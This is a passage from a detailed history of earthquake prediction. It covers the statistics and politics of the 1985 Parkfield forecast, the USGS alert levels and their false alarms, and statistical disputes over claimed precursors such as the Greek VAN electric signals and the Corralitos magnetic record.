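| 1857 | 1 | 1857.0 | 1857.9 | 1858.4 |
| 1881 | 2 | 1881.1 | 1879.6 | 1879.2 |
| 1901 | 3 | 1901.2 | 1901.3 | 1900.0 |
| 1922 | 4 | 1922.2 | 1922.9 | 1920.8 |
| 1934 | 5 | 1934.4 | 1944.6 | 1941.6 |
| 1966 | 6 | 1966.5 | 1966.3 | 1962.4 |
| Next | 7 | 2004.7 | 1988.0 ± 5.2 | 1983.2 ± 16.6 |

The margin of 5.2 years has two sources. The five dates scatter about their fitted line by 1.1 years, and the line's position when extended to the seventh earthquake is uncertain by 1.2 years. Together these give a standard error of 1.6 years. Fitting a line to five dates requires estimating two quantities, which leaves only three degrees of freedom, so a 95% interval requires multiplying the standard error by 3.18 instead of the 1.96 used for a large sample.

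Including the 1934 earthquake raises the scatter from 1.1 years to 4.4. The 95% interval then runs from the middle of 1966, just after the last earthquake, to the end of 1999. Almost all the precision of the forecast came from leaving out that earthquake. Bakun and Lindh's draft mentioned the line fitted to all six dates, which put the next earthquake in the spring of 1983, but gave no margin of error for it. The published paper includes only the line fitted without 1934.

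Even the wider interval ends almost five years before the earthquake. Fitting a line to the dates assumes that the earthquakes follow a fixed schedule, so that a late one does not delay the next. If the timing of each earthquake instead depends on when the last one happened, the forecast should use the intervals between them. These average 21.9 years with a standard deviation of 7.2, which puts the next earthquake at 1988 ± 22 years. That range includes 2004, but it is too wide to be much help in deciding when to have instruments ready. Northwestern University's *Forecasting earthquakes that get off schedule* (2023) describes a more recent model that uses the order and timing of all past earthquakes, instead of only their average interval and the time since the last.

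In note 29 of their paper, Bakun and Lindh called the significance of the 95% interval "extremely limited" because they had three degrees of freedom and the errors did not seem to follow a normal distribution. A separate analysis by Lindh gave a 67% probability of an earthquake by the spring of 1993. If earthquakes came at random at the same average rate, the probability would be 31%.

James Savage, another USGS scientist, found a further problem with the closing date in *The Parkfield prediction fallacy* (1993). A 95% interval normally leaves a 2.5% chance that the earthquake comes before the window and 2.5% that it comes after, but by 1985 scientists knew that it had not come early. Savage argued that the whole 5% should therefore fall after the window, which would have closed it in October 1991, over a year before the official date.

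### How the forecast became official

The National Earthquake Prediction Evaluation Council, which had rejected Brady's prediction, considered Parkfield in November 1984. Its chairman was Lynn Sykes, a proponent of the dilatancy-diffusion model. *Minutes of the National Earthquake Prediction Evaluation Council* (Shearer, 1985) reproduces the draft that Lindh handed out, which gives a window of only 1988.0 ± 1.8 years. The 1.8 years is twice the average misfit of the five dates and makes no allowance for the small sample or for extending the line. Lindh gave 1988 ± 4 years in his presentation.

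The council endorsed "the general aspects" of the prediction, including its four-year margin, and agreed that no other project in the American programme was as likely to produce a successful prediction. The council mostly discussed how to use the opportunity. James Dieterich saw benefits for public education, and Robert Wallace wanted to rehearse a formal warning. The minutes record no debate about leaving out the 1934 earthquake.

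The council was also not fully independent of the work. McEvilly was a member and attended the meeting, and USGS's *Studies Forecasting Moderate Earthquake Near Parkfield, Calif. Receive Official Endorsement* (1985) names him, Bakun and Lindh among the researchers behind the forecast. At the meeting, McEvilly warned that the council might have a conflict of interest if it reviewed predictions it had helped to guide.

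California's own evaluation council also accepted the forecast, and USGS announced both endorsements on 5 April 1985. USGS gave a probability of "over 90 percent" for an earthquake of magnitude 5.5 to 6 between 1985 and 1993. It called this a long-term prediction, a term the councils used for windows of a few years to a few decades. Both councils added that the rupture might continue southeast and produce a larger earthquake, though they considered the evidence for this speculative. With this backing, USGS provided a million dollars for instruments, which the state matched, and USGS and the state set up a system of alert levels. The official window closed on 31 December 1992.

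Sources still disagree about how precise the prediction was. The USGS calls it unusually precise in place, time and magnitude. In *The 2004 Parkfield Earthquake, the 1985 Prediction, and Characteristic Earthquakes*, Jackson and Kagan (2006) consider it too vague in several respects to count as an earthquake prediction. The official documents give different windows, magnitudes and probabilities, which partly supports their complaint.

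### Other ways to estimate the wait

Five intervals are too few to show how much the wait at Parkfield varies. Stuart Nishenko and Ray Buland tried to solve this problem in 1987 by pooling intervals from faults around the world, after dividing each by the average for its own fault. This method assumes that every fault is equally regular. As Roeloffs and Langbein explain, the pooled intervals fitted a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithms of the intervals follow a bell curve, with a spread, or shape factor, of 0.21. With a typical interval of 21 years at Parkfield, about two-thirds of waits should then last between 17 and 26 years.

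Savage tested that assumption by generating artificial series from the Nishenko-Buland distribution. Only 2% of them fitted it as badly as the real Parkfield intervals did. When he fitted a lognormal to Parkfield alone, he got a shape factor of 0.35, which widens the two-thirds range to between 15 and 30 years. Savage (1991), in *Criticism of some forecasts of the National Earthquake Prediction Evaluation Council*, put the chance of an earthquake between 1985 and 1993 at about 60%, give or take 20. He also pointed out that the approach used in the official 30-year forecasts of 1988 would have given the southern Santa Cruz Mountains section of the San Andreas, which broke in October 1989, only a 5% chance of breaking before mid-1993.

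The list of earthquakes may have been incomplete. Central California has no instrumental records from before 1898. Tousson Toppozada, of the state geological survey, searched historical sources and in 1992 reported several forgotten earthquakes above magnitude 5.25 within 100 kilometres of Parkfield. Two of them, in 1877 and 1908, appear to have been on the San Andreas. They were smaller than those already on the list, so a defender of the characteristic model could reasonably leave them out. Including them shortens the typical interval to 12.9 years and doubles the shape factor to 0.70, which leaves little regularity.

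In *Statistical Aspects of Parkfield Earthquake Sequence and Parkfield Prediction Experiment*, Kagan (1997) argued that selection could explain why the Parkfield earthquakes were similar in size. He used the rate of movement on the fault and a modified Gutenberg-Richter law to estimate that the yearly chance of a magnitude 6 earthquake starting there was below 1%.

The published figures are enough to calculate what each estimate implied in 1985 and how surprising the eventual 38.25-year wait was. Every figure in the middle column except the published 95% assumes that no earthquake had occurred by the start of 1985.

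| Estimate | Chance of an earthquake from 1985 to the end of 1992 | Chance of a wait of 38.25 years or more |
|---|---|---|
| Bakun and Lindh, without 1934 | 95% (as published) | 0.1% |
| Same method, with 1934 | 77% | 1.2% |
| Nishenko and Buland, shape 0.21 | 82% | 0.2% |
| Savage, shape 0.35 | 60% | 4.3% |
| With 1877 and 1908, shape 0.70 | 50% | 6.0% |
| Random timing, one every 21.9 years | 31% | 17% |
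| Kagan, taking 1% a year | 8% | 68% |

Bakun and Lindh's estimate and Nishenko and Buland's both did very badly. Taken literally, the physical model did even worse than the 0.1% figure, because it ruled out late earthquakes altogether. Savage's estimate did better than the table shows. He derived both the typical interval and the shape factor from only five intervals, and allowing for the error in each raises the chance of a 38-year wait from 4.3% to about 10%.

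The last column is not enough to choose between the models, because a single long wait will always favour models that give long waits a higher probability. The earlier earthquakes suggest regular recurrence instead. If they came at random, five intervals would be as even as those at Parkfield only about 1.6% of the time. But this figure has the same selection problem as retrospective precursor claims, because seismologists chose Parkfield for its regular-looking record. About one in 60 fault sections with random earthquakes would look that regular by chance.

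Forecasts covering longer periods were easier to get right. In 1988 a working group on California earthquake probabilities used the Nishenko-Buland distribution to estimate that Parkfield had an over 90% chance of a magnitude 6 earthquake before 2018. The 2004 earthquake fulfilled that forecast, but the chance would have been about 75% even if earthquakes occurred randomly at an average rate of one every 22 years.

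### Whether the earthquake was overdue

Paul Davis and colleagues showed in 1989 that the estimated probability of an earthquake can fall as the wait for it grows. A long wait suggests that the fault is closer to failure, but it is also evidence that the intervals between its earthquakes are longer and more variable than the earlier record implied. Once the wait is well beyond the average, the second effect can outweigh the first, so the Parkfield earthquake did not necessarily become more likely each year as the window ran out.

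The chance of an earthquake at Parkfield in the next year can be estimated roughly by adding the current wait to the five past intervals, as if the wait had just ended, and fitting a new lognormal distribution. The estimate falls from about 13% after 30 years without an earthquake to 10% after 40 years and 6% after 60 years.

Roeloffs and Langbein note that this conflicts with the physical picture of a fault on which strain keeps building. The conflict comes partly from the choice of distribution. According to *The Paradox of the expected Time until the Next Earthquake* (1997), the expected remaining wait eventually grows with time under a lognormal distribution but shrinks under several others, including a uniform one. These distributions differ most for very long waits, and in 1985 the longest known interval at Parkfield was 32 years, so the data could not show whether the earthquake was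 overdue.

### The strain budget

Surveyors could estimate the time between earthquakes without using the earlier dates. They repeatedly measured distances across the fault to estimate how much slip the 1966 earthquake had released and how quickly the fault was again falling behind the motion of the plates. Dividing the slip by that rate gives the time needed to build up enough strain for a similar earthquake. Shearer's minutes of the council's July 1985 meeting record Paul Segall's conclusion that the survey data fit a patch that had stayed locked since 1966 better than one that had been slipping undetected.

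Segall and Ruth Harris estimated that the next earthquake was most likely between 1984 and 1989 but might not come until 1995. They could get a recharge time as long as 29 years only by assuming that the deep part of the fault moved at 22 millimetres a year or less, whereas geological evidence favoured about 33. In 1990 Wayne Thatcher and Segall calculated an even shorter recharge time. In one of their models the patch was completely locked between earthquakes and had slipped 400 millimetres in 1966, so at 33 millimetres a year it would recharge in 12 years, by 1978. At that rate it would have built up about 1.3 metres of unreleased slip by 2004, three times what it released in 1966.

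The strain estimates were therefore also wrong about the date, and the shortest was further off than Bakun and Lindh's prediction. Roeloffs and Langbein treat stored strain as necessary but not sufficient for another earthquake like that of 1966. The fault could keep accumulating strain and release it later in a larger rupture.

Other earthquakes may have contributed to the delay. In May 1983 a magnitude 6.7 earthquake struck Coalinga, about 40 kilometres northeast of Parkfield, and slowed creep near Middle Mountain for about a year. Robert Simpson and colleagues calculated that the Coalinga earthquake could have postponed the Parkfield earthquake by up to a year or two if friction on the San Andreas was low, but would have brought it forward if friction was high. Yehuda Ben-Zion and colleagues proposed that movement deep on the fault was still slowing down after the 1857 earthquake, which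 would add another year or two to each interval between Parkfield earthquakes. Together, these effects would explain only a small part of a delay of more than eleven years.

The delay may not have had an outside cause. In 1993 Ben-Zion and James Rice simulated the fault with steady movement below and to the northwest of the Parkfield patch. They adjusted the model to produce a magnitude 6 earthquake every 22 years on average, but the intervals were irregular and the pattern of foreshocks was different each time. Jie Huang and Donald Turcotte had found similar irregularity in 1990 with a much simpler model of two sliding blocks joined by springs. The small block represented Parkfield, and the large one represented the section that broke in 1857. The motion was chaotic, and the small block's earthquakes often became irregular before the large block slipped.

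## The Parkfield alert system and its false alarms, 1985 to 2003

USGS used the Parkfield forecast to decide where to put its instruments, but it still needed a precursor to warn people days or hours ahead. In late 1985 its scientists drew up a plan for turning instrument readings into public warnings. California had agreed to match the federal money for instruments if USGS made a serious attempt to predict the earthquake. In *The USGS plan for short-term prediction of the anticipated Parkfield earthquake*, Bakun (1988) accepted that short-term warnings were not yet feasible in general, but thought one might be possible at Parkfield if the next earthquake followed the pattern of earlier ones, especially those of 1934 and 1966.

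### What the instruments measured

Scientists from USGS and 13 other institutions eventually ran 21 networks of instruments to look for changes before the earthquake, and ten more to record the shaking and its effects. Six of the 21 had thresholds for raising an alert. Roeloffs and Langbein give their sensitivity as of November 1992:

| Network | What it measures | Sites | Smallest detectable change | Readings |
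|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seismometers | Small earthquakes | 40 | Magnitude 1.0 | Continuous |
| Creepmeters | Aseismic slip at the surface, with a wire across the fault | 13 | 0.01 mm | Every 10 minutes |
| Borehole strainmeters | Squeezing and stretching of the rock | 6 | 1 part in a billion | Every 10 minutes |
| Two-colour laser | Distances from a central station to points around it, many across the fault | 18 lines | 1 mm | Three times a week |
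| Wells | Groundwater level | 10 | 1 mm | Every 15 minutes |
| Magnetometers | Strength of the magnetic field | 7 | 0.25 nanotesla | Every 10 minutes |

A strain of one part in a billion is a change of one millimetre in 1,000 kilometres. The laser uses two colours because air slows them by slightly different amounts, which lets surveyors correct for the air along the path. The other networks, which measured such things as radon, soil hydrogen and electrical resistivity, had no thresholds.

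Chinese and Soviet seismologists often reported precursors hundreds of kilometres from an earthquake. The Parkfield scientists expected them close to where the rupture would begin, because laboratory work on friction suggested that a fault might slip slowly there before it broke. In 1992 Terry Tullis and William Stuart calculated that such slip could strain the rock at the surface by 5 to 40 parts per billion over the last several days before an earthquake. They expected the strainmeters to detect this but the creepmeters to miss it, because the slip would not reach the surface. In an earlier model by Stuart and others, surface creep accelerated one to three years before the earthquake.

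Slow slip was harder to detect than the table suggests, because the strainmeters' background noise is greater over longer periods. A magnitude 4.7 earthquake in October 1992 shifted their readings by at most 20 parts in a billion. If the same slip had taken two or three days instead of seconds, the noise would have hidden it. Much of the range Tullis and Stuart predicted may therefore have been too small to detect.

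### From a reading to an alert

The USGS based the alert thresholds for earthquakes and creep on what people had observed before the 1966 earthquake. It had no such records for the other instruments, so it set their thresholds by how rarely a signal of a given size should appear. A computer usually detected a signal and paged a scientist.

The plan had five levels, rising from an ordinary background state through D, C and B to A. An earthquake deep under Middle Mountain, where the 1934 and 1966 ruptures began, triggered level D at magnitude 1.5, C at 2.5, B at 3.5 and A at 4.5. Earthquakes elsewhere on the Parkfield section could raise the level no higher than C.

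Signals on two networks could also combine to raise the alert level. In January 1986, a magnitude 2.2 earthquake and a change in a well two days later, each enough for a level D alert, together raised the level to C. But the well and creepmeter on Middle Mountain changed together so often that in 1988 USGS kept the level at D, describing the changes in its alert log as a "familiar combination". This was sensible, but it meant scientists were adjusting the rules as the data came in, which a strict prospective test does not allow.

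The state's Office of Emergency Services wanted USGS to report every change in alert level. According to Shearer's minutes of the national evaluation council's March 1986 meeting, the office reasoned that the state might have just 24 hours to act if USGS called only at the highest level. The council adopted the plan provisionally, for about six months. Under a later version, USGS notified the office at all but the two lowest levels. At level A, USGS gave a 37% chance of the expected magnitude 6 earthquake within 72 hours, and the office issued a public warning. The office also sent a brochure about the prediction to more than 122,000 households. A survey of three communities found that almost everyone had heard of the prediction and many had prepared for the earthquake.

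### Where the 37% came from

*Parkfield, California, earthquake prediction scenarios and response plans* (Bakun, Breckenridge and colleagues, 1987) set out the official plan but gave few details of the calculation. Michael and Jones reconstructed the calculation in *A Reevaluation of the Seismicity Alert Probabilities at Parkfield, California* (1995), with the help of an unpublished manuscript from 1986.

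The planners first estimated how often a foreshock should occur. They assumed that half of Parkfield mainshocks would have one of magnitude 5, and that a mainshock came every 21.7 years:

foreshocks per year = 0.5 / 21.7 = 0.023

They then used the earthquakes recorded around Middle Mountain from 1971 to 1984 to estimate the yearly number N of ordinary earthquakes of magnitude M or above:

N = 73.1 × 10^(−0.62M)

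For magnitude 4.5 this gives 0.12 a year, or about one every eight years. Dividing 0.023 by 0.12 gives 0.19, which the planners took as the probability that such an earthquake was a foreshock. They multiplied this by 0.79, because some mainshocks would come more than three days after their foreshocks, and got about 15%.

The last step allowed for the belief that the earthquake was due. Random timing would give a mainshock a 4.6% chance each year, but the model behind the 1988 date gave 15% at the start of 1986, about 3.25 times as much. The planners combined these figures using a formula that Utsu had published in 1979. In effect, it multiplies the odds by 3.25:

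0.153 / 0.847 × 3.25 = 0.59, and 0.59 / 1.59 = 0.37

Without the model that had also produced the 1988 date, USGS would have announced a chance of about 15% instead of 37%.

The calculation also wrongly divided foreshocks by ordinary earthquakes. This gives a ratio, not a probability, and the result would exceed 100% above about magnitude 5.7. The correct denominator is all earthquakes, including foreshocks. At magnitude 4.5 the correction makes little difference, reducing the result from 0.19 to 0.16.

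### Two A alerts

USGS had designed the system to produce an A alert about once every 55 months, with two out of three being false alarms. The first A alert came on 20 October 1992, after the magnitude 4.7 earthquake at Middle Mountain. According to *Earthquake Research at Parkfield 1993 and Beyond* (1993), a review by a NEPEC working group, USGS notified the emergency office of a B alert eighteen minutes after the earthquake. It raised the alert to A six minutes later, and the office broadcast it to state agencies and local governments eight minutes after that. The office thought it could hardly have acted faster.

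Even so, this was too slow for the pattern on which USGS had based the system. In 1966 the mainshock came only 17 minutes after the foreshock, so a repeat would have struck a minute before the emergency office received its first message.

The 72 hours passed without a larger earthquake, and officials announced the end of the alert at a news conference. On 26 October a magnitude 3.9 earthquake triggered a B alert, which lasted three days.

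The magnitude 4.7 earthquake of 20 October was smaller than the 1934 and 1966 foreshocks and about 5 kilometres southeast of them. Its seismogram looked most like that of a 1975 earthquake, which was not followed by a larger one. Scientists also looked back for precursors of the October earthquake. At the start of the month, creep had accelerated directly above its source, the water in a well had dropped by 13 centimetres, and two small earthquakes had occurred in almost the same place. But the creepmeters had recorded eight similar bursts of creep since 1988, and only one had been followed by earthquakes beneath the instruments.

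The second A alert came in November 1993, after a magnitude 4.8 earthquake under Middle Mountain. Caltech's report for that week mentions a sequence of possible foreshocks and a public earthquake warning. USGS again put the chance of a mainshock at 37%, and again none followed. Michael and Jones cite a study that identified three earlier occurrences of the same earthquake, in June 1934, 1939 and 1959. Only the 1934 occurrence came shortly before a mainshock.

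Two false alarms are weak evidence against the 37% figure, because even if it was correct, there was a 40% chance that both alerts would fail. But scientists were soon quoting much lower probabilities. After a magnitude 5.0 earthquake in December 1994, Michael estimated in the Los Angeles Times article *5.0 Quake on San Andreas Fault Not Seen as Foreshock* that the chance of a sizable earthquake by Friday would be only 2.5 to 5% by the next morning.

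### The revised probabilities

Michael and Jones used a formula that Duncan Agnew and Jones had published in 1991:

P = FC / (FC + B)

Here C is the chance of a mainshock, F is the share of mainshocks with a foreshock of the observed size, and B is the chance of an ordinary earthquake of that size in the same area.

Michael and Jones revised all three inputs. After the forecast failed, they lowered the estimated yearly chance of a mainshock from 15% to 10%. They raised the estimated rate of ordinary earthquakes, partly because Parkfield had become more active since October 1992. They also lowered the assumed share of mainshocks with large foreshocks. Two of the last four Parkfield mainshocks had foreshocks within one magnitude unit of the mainshock, compared with about 15% of similar Californian earthquakes. But at the Californian rate, at least two of four mainshocks would have such foreshocks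 11% of the time, so they did not think they could justify a special rate for Parkfield.

The probability that a magnitude 4.5 earthquake under Middle Mountain was a foreshock dropped from 37% to 7%, or about 13 ordinary earthquakes for every foreshock. Michael and Jones preferred to count earthquakes along the whole Parkfield section, because nobody knew where the three oldest mainshocks had begun, and this reduced the probability to 4%. Counting only earthquakes very close to the 1966 foreshock raised it to 13%, but assumed that the next sequence would start in the same place.

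USGS later changed its alert thresholds. Its revised table, with probabilities from 1996, lists 0.68% for level D, 2.8% for level C and 11% for level B. Under the new thresholds, the October 1992 earthquake would apparently have reached only level C, and the November 1993 earthquake only level B.

Level A still meant a 37% probability of a mainshock, but an earthquake could now trigger it only if its seismic waves and location matched those of the magnitude 5 foreshock of 1934 and 1966. Rapid creep on several instruments could also trigger it. Michael and Jones had objected to the foreshock rule when a colleague suggested it. Seismologists had observed that foreshock only twice, both times before a mainshock. Two cases are too few to estimate how often it might occur without a mainshock, or to support 37% or any other probability.

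### Signals without an earthquake

Roeloffs and Langbein's tally, published in 1994, lists one A, four B, 42 C and 109 D alerts, but it ends before the second A alert. The expected earthquake followed none of these 156 alerts. USGS counts only unsuccessful A alerts as false alarms, because the lower levels did not lead to public warnings.

Three of the four B alerts followed earthquakes of magnitude 3.5 to 4.4. The other came in March 1991, when creepmeters recorded 5 millimetres of movement in 16 hours during rain. Rain caused false signals so often that the revised rules lower the alert level for creep after a wet week, unless other data support the signal. Most C and D alerts came from creep, accompanying changes in well water, or small earthquakes under Middle Mountain. Roeloffs and Langbein report that the strainmeters never met even their lowest threshold, though the USGS log includes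 D alerts from them in 1988 and 1989.

Several times a year, the water level in the well on Middle Mountain changed by a few centimetres to 20 centimetres, at the same time as creep on the fault nearby. Scientists elsewhere had reported similar changes as earthquake precursors. Recording the changes even when no earthquake followed was valuable because it showed that they were routine at Parkfield.

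Unusual readings on several instruments at once were not a reliable warning either. In April 1989, electrical measurements suggested that the ground's resistivity had changed by 10 to 18%, while two strainmeters showed unusual readings. Over the next two months, seismic waves from a vibrating machine also took an unusual amount of time to cross part of the same area. The largest earthquake that followed was only about magnitude 4 and came about a month after the first signals. The resistivity change was about a hundred times larger than laboratory experiments would predict from the strain.

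### The quiet that came from the magnitude scale

The most publicised signal at Parkfield was an apparent lack of small earthquakes. Max Wyss and colleagues reported that earthquakes of magnitude 2 or more had become less frequent in 1986, a pattern called seismic quiescence. They argued that a quiet period of a year and a half had preceded a moderate earthquake at Parkfield that August, and that about four and a half years of quiet should precede the mainshock. They therefore expected the mainshock around 1990, and no later than March 1992.

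Other evidence seemed to support the forecast. Wyss and colleagues found that the laser measurements showed slower movement on the fault from September 1986. The b-value rose from 1.1 to 1.4, which meant that the proportion of larger earthquakes had fallen, and the average depth of earthquakes increased by about a kilometre. Stuart proposed slow slip on a nearly horizontal fault about 10 kilometres down as a physical cause. But John Langbein found that the change in the laser data was significant only at the 80% level, and that a clearer change had occurred in 1987.

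The quiescence came from changes over the years in how seismologists calculated magnitudes for the USGS catalogue. If a new method lowers every magnitude by 0.1 and the b-value is near 1, the number of earthquakes counted above any fixed threshold falls by about a fifth. Magnitudes for a single earthquake could vary by more than 0.1. Roeloffs and Langbein give the August 1986 earthquake a magnitude of 3.7, while the USGS alert log lists it as 3.4.

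USGS seismologists had warned about the changes before Wyss and others published, but did not show until 1992 that the changes explained the apparent quiescence. The forecast was already failing by then. Its failure could not show whether quiescence precedes earthquakes, because no quiescence had occurred.

Small earthquakes became more common in August 1990, even after allowing for the changes in magnitude. The increase was statistically significant by December. The rate had returned to normal by mid-1992, again without a mainshock.

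### Why the experiment continued

After the official window closed, the council's working group, chaired by Bradford Hager of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, concluded that the original model was too simple and that the window should have been wider to allow for the possibility that the model's assumptions were wrong. The group nevertheless recommended that USGS continue the experiment and give it high priority.

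In its report, NEPEC called for a long-term commitment to Parkfield, mainly because it still seemed the likeliest place in the United States to record a moderate earthquake at close range. Most estimates put the chance at around 10% a year. These relied on the same six earthquake dates as the failed forecast, and if earthquakes occurred at random at the same average rate, the chance would be only 4 or 5%. NEPEC did not promise a quick result. Even at 10% a year, there was a 35% chance of waiting more than ten years.

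Some people wanted to move the instruments to the Hayward fault, which runs through the cities east of San Francisco Bay. Since the experiment began, two earthquakes of about magnitude 7 had struck California near large populations, in areas with fewer instruments than Parkfield. The group replied that nobody yet knew which instruments, if any, would detect a precursor, so nobody knew what to install near a city. Moving the instruments would also lose the benefit of years of measurements that scientists needed to recognise an unusual signal.

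Closing Parkfield would have saved little money. The internal budget was $1.4 million a year, but most of it paid scientists whom USGS would have employed anyway. Including outside grants, the group estimated the real saving at about $600,000 a year, just over 1% of the national earthquake programme's budget.

The group also considered the alerts useful practice. Officials had based a statewide response plan on the Parkfield plan in 1990, and the seven counties involved in the October alert gave mostly favourable reports. The group's criticisms were that USGS had arranged no regular outside review, that some researchers released data slowly, and that some project chiefs had stayed for only a year.

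### Faster slip after 1993

The strongest sign of a change in the fault came after the window had closed. *Slip-rate increase at Parkfield in 1993 detected by high-precision EDM* (Langbein, Gwyther and colleagues, 1999) reported that both the laser and a set of borehole strainmeters detected a change in the ground's movement from 1993. The laser data implied that slip on the fault increased by 4.6 millimetres a year (standard error 0.9). The two networks had different sources of noise, so an instrument fault was unlikely to explain both results.

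Four earthquakes above magnitude 4 under Middle Mountain in the two years from late 1992 also supported the result. They were the largest there since intensive measurements began in 1985. But a long drought had ended in early 1993, and water entering the ground can move survey markers and strain the rock. Langbein and colleagues thought this an unlikely explanation, because the three laser lines that contributed most to the result responded little to seasonal rain, but the researchers could not rule out some effect on the strainmeters.

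These changes would have looked like a convincing precursor if a magnitude 6 earthquake had struck in 1994 or 1995, but none did. By mid-1998 the laser measurements showed that slip had returned to its earlier rate, though the strainmeters did not show the same return. A magnitude 4.0 earthquake prompted another B alert in February 1999, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Parkfield, Focus of Earthquake Watchers, Stirred by 4.0 Temblor*, but the mainshock still did not come.

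## Electric, magnetic and other claimed signals under statistical test, 1981 to 2004

The Parkfield scientists set thresholds for their instruments and logged every alert, so anyone could count the false alarms. Few other precursor claims of the period had such a record. Critics often had to work out what a claimant had predicted, or what an instrument normally recorded, before they could test the claim.

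### Electric signals in Greece

The longest dispute was over the VAN method, named for the initials of the Greek scientists P. Varotsos, K. Alexopoulos and K. Nomicos. In 1981 they reported that weak electrical changes in the ground came before earthquakes. At each station they measured the voltage between buried electrodes, with one pair running north to south and another east to west. The readings went to Athens, where the group searched them for "seismic electric signals", slow changes that were supposedly stronger before larger earthquakes.

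Several mechanisms could generate such a signal. Quartz produces a voltage under pressure, charged defects in other minerals may line up when stress reaches a critical level, and water moving through rock carries charge. It was harder to explain how the signal could travel 100 kilometres or more to a station. Critics calculated that small earthquakes could not produce a signal strong enough to travel that far. The group replied that this calculation treated the crust as flat layers, whereas faults conduct electricity better than the surrounding rock and could carry the signal.

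The group sent out its predictions by telegram in the 1980s. It claimed to predict earthquakes above magnitude 5 to within 0.7 magnitude units and 100 kilometres, from several hours to a few weeks ahead. These limits are loose. A circle with a radius of 100 kilometres has almost a quarter of the area of Greece, and if the b-value is 1, earthquakes above magnitude 4.3 are five times as common as those above 5.

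Robert Geller lists how the claims also changed in an opinion piece that the Seismological Society of America (1997) reprinted. In 1981 Varotsos claimed to detect a signal minutes before every earthquake of magnitude 2.6 or more within 80 kilometres of his observatory. By 1996 he claimed only to predict earthquakes of about magnitude 5 and above, one or two months in advance.

Most of the statistical argument concerned the group's predictions from January 1987 to November 1989, which it published as a complete list in 1991. For earthquakes of magnitude 5 or more, the Japanese seismologist Hamada found that 6 of 12 predictions had succeeded, and estimated that this was four times the success rate of random predictions. That estimate implies a random success rate of one in eight, at which at least 6 of 12 predictions would succeed by luck only about 0.2% of the time.

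That calculation assumes that every prediction had the same one-in-eight chance of success. But earthquakes cluster, so a prediction made during an active sequence is more likely to succeed, regardless of what the electrodes show. If the timing of the predictions raised each one's chance to 30%, six or more successes would occur about 12% of the time.

In *Evaluating the statistical validity beyond chance of 'VAN' earthquake precursors*, Mulargia and Gasperini (1992) tested the VAN group's list of predictions under every combination of scoring rules that the group had considered, and concluded that chance could explain the successes. They also found that earthquakes of magnitude 5.8 or more were followed by predictions with the same epicentre and magnitude more often than chance would explain. Mulargia and Gasperini (1996) reassessed the predictions in *VAN* and counted 13 earthquakes that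 were followed within 11 days by a prediction for a nearby place. They then applied the same rules to new predictions from 1990 to 1992, allowing for the network's smaller size. These predictions had no significant association with later earthquakes, but still tended to follow earlier ones.

Kagan (1996), in *VAN Earthquake Predictions*, found that VAN's predictions beat chance under the group's own updated rules. But a simple rule based only on earthquake clustering did as well or better, and VAN's success became statistically insignificant when he removed dependent earthquakes, such as aftershocks, from the catalogue.

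Luen and Stark (2008) later showed in *Testing earthquake predictions* that a simple rule can pass a test that ignores clustering. Their rule was to wait for any earthquake of magnitude 5.5 or more, then predict another at least as large within 21 days and 50 kilometres. It required only the instruments used to locate earthquakes, and it predicted only about 5% of the earthquakes. But it did far better than chance against a null model that shuffled the earthquakes' dates, because the shuffling removed the clusters.

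The VAN group rejected its critics' methods. *Basic principles for evaluating an earthquake prediction method* (Varotsos, Eftaxias and colleagues, 1996) cited four independent studies that had found success rates far beyond chance. The group also argued that the critics' scoring would make even a perfect method appear to fail. *A review on the statistical significance of VAN predictions* describes a hypothetical method that predicts every earthquake above a certain magnitude, with no false alarms. Under the critics' requirements, this method would appear to predict only 23% of earthquakes, and its signals would appear to come after them. Mismatched magnitude thresholds can cause part of this problem. Only about half of earthquakes above magnitude 5.0 reach 5.3, so a method that perfectly predicts the larger ones would appear to miss the other half if it were scored on all earthquakes above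 5.0.

The two sides also disagreed about what counted as a success. The group reported a success rate of 79%, which fell to 45% if the earthquake itself, and not just the prediction, had to reach magnitude 5. The group considered this requirement unfair because its predictions had a stated margin of error. However, that margin also meant that many more small earthquakes could match a prediction by chance.

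The VAN group's complaints about scoring do not answer Kagan's result, which used the group's own rules. The wording of the predictions also made them hard to test. Mulargia and Gasperini (1996), in *Precursor candidacy and validation*, complained of a "chronic fuzziness" that allowed different interpretations. David Rhoades and Frank Evison found a technical flaw in Mulargia and Gasperini's 1992 procedure, but they also thought that objective tests could not begin until the method and the null hypothesis were fully defined. In *Reply to “The VAN earthquake predictions”*, the group accepted their criticism of Mulargia and Gasperini but rejected their condition for testing VAN.

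Some of the signals were man-made. Geller and colleagues cite work that traced some to industry, and another study matched one to digital radio transmissions from a military base. The group that reported the signals maintained that its criteria could separate such noise from real signals, but French researchers reported in 2002 that man-made signals could meet those criteria.

The method nevertheless attracted money and publicity. Geller reports a claim that Varotsos and his colleagues had received about 40% of the funds of Greece's earthquake-protection organisation over ten years, without peer review. After the Kobe earthquake of 1995, Japanese supporters promoted the method on television and in an 80-page comic called *Earthquakes can be predicted!*

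The group has continued to revise its method. Since 2001 it has used "natural time", which replaces clock time with the order of events, to identify signals and narrow down the date of the expected earthquake. It posted one alarm two weeks before a magnitude 6.9 earthquake in Greece in February 2008. The Greek seismologist Gerassimos Papadopoulos objected that the group's reports were too ambiguous to count as successes, and in 2011 an international commission concluded that it could not validate the group's claims.

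### The magnetic record at Corralitos

A magnetic signal before the Loma Prieta earthquake in California seemed more promising because the instrument was only 7 kilometres from the epicentre. The earthquake, of about magnitude 7, struck on 17 October 1989. Antony Fraser-Smith of Stanford University was running the sensor near Corralitos, in the Santa Cruz Mountains, for research on communication with Navy submarines, according to Science Notes, a magazine from the University of California, Santa Cruz.

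Fraser-Smith, Bernardi and colleagues (1990), in *Low-frequency magnetic field measurements near the epicenter*, described four anomalies in the weeks before it:

| When | What changed | Frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| From about 12 September | A signal appeared in a narrow band | 0.05 to 0.2 Hz |
| From 5 October | Background noise rose | Almost the whole range of the sensor, 0.01 to 10 Hz |
| One day before | Background noise dipped | 0.2 to 5 Hz |
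| About three hours before | Activity rose to an exceptional level | 0.01 to 0.5 Hz |

A second system at Stanford, 52 kilometres from the epicentre, recorded nothing unusual. But it measured only frequencies above 10 Hz, so it could not confirm or contradict the signal at Corralitos.

Researchers proposed that water moving through the rock had generated the magnetic field, or that rising stress had made the rock conduct electricity better and so strengthened natural magnetic noise. None of the explanations was fully satisfactory, but USGS research treated the noise as a possibly significant precursor, according to *Studies Detail Possible Precursors to Loma Prieta Earthquake*, a 1993 Los Angeles Times article. By late 2008, more than 200 publications had cited the original paper, and it had helped inspire sensor networks and satellites.

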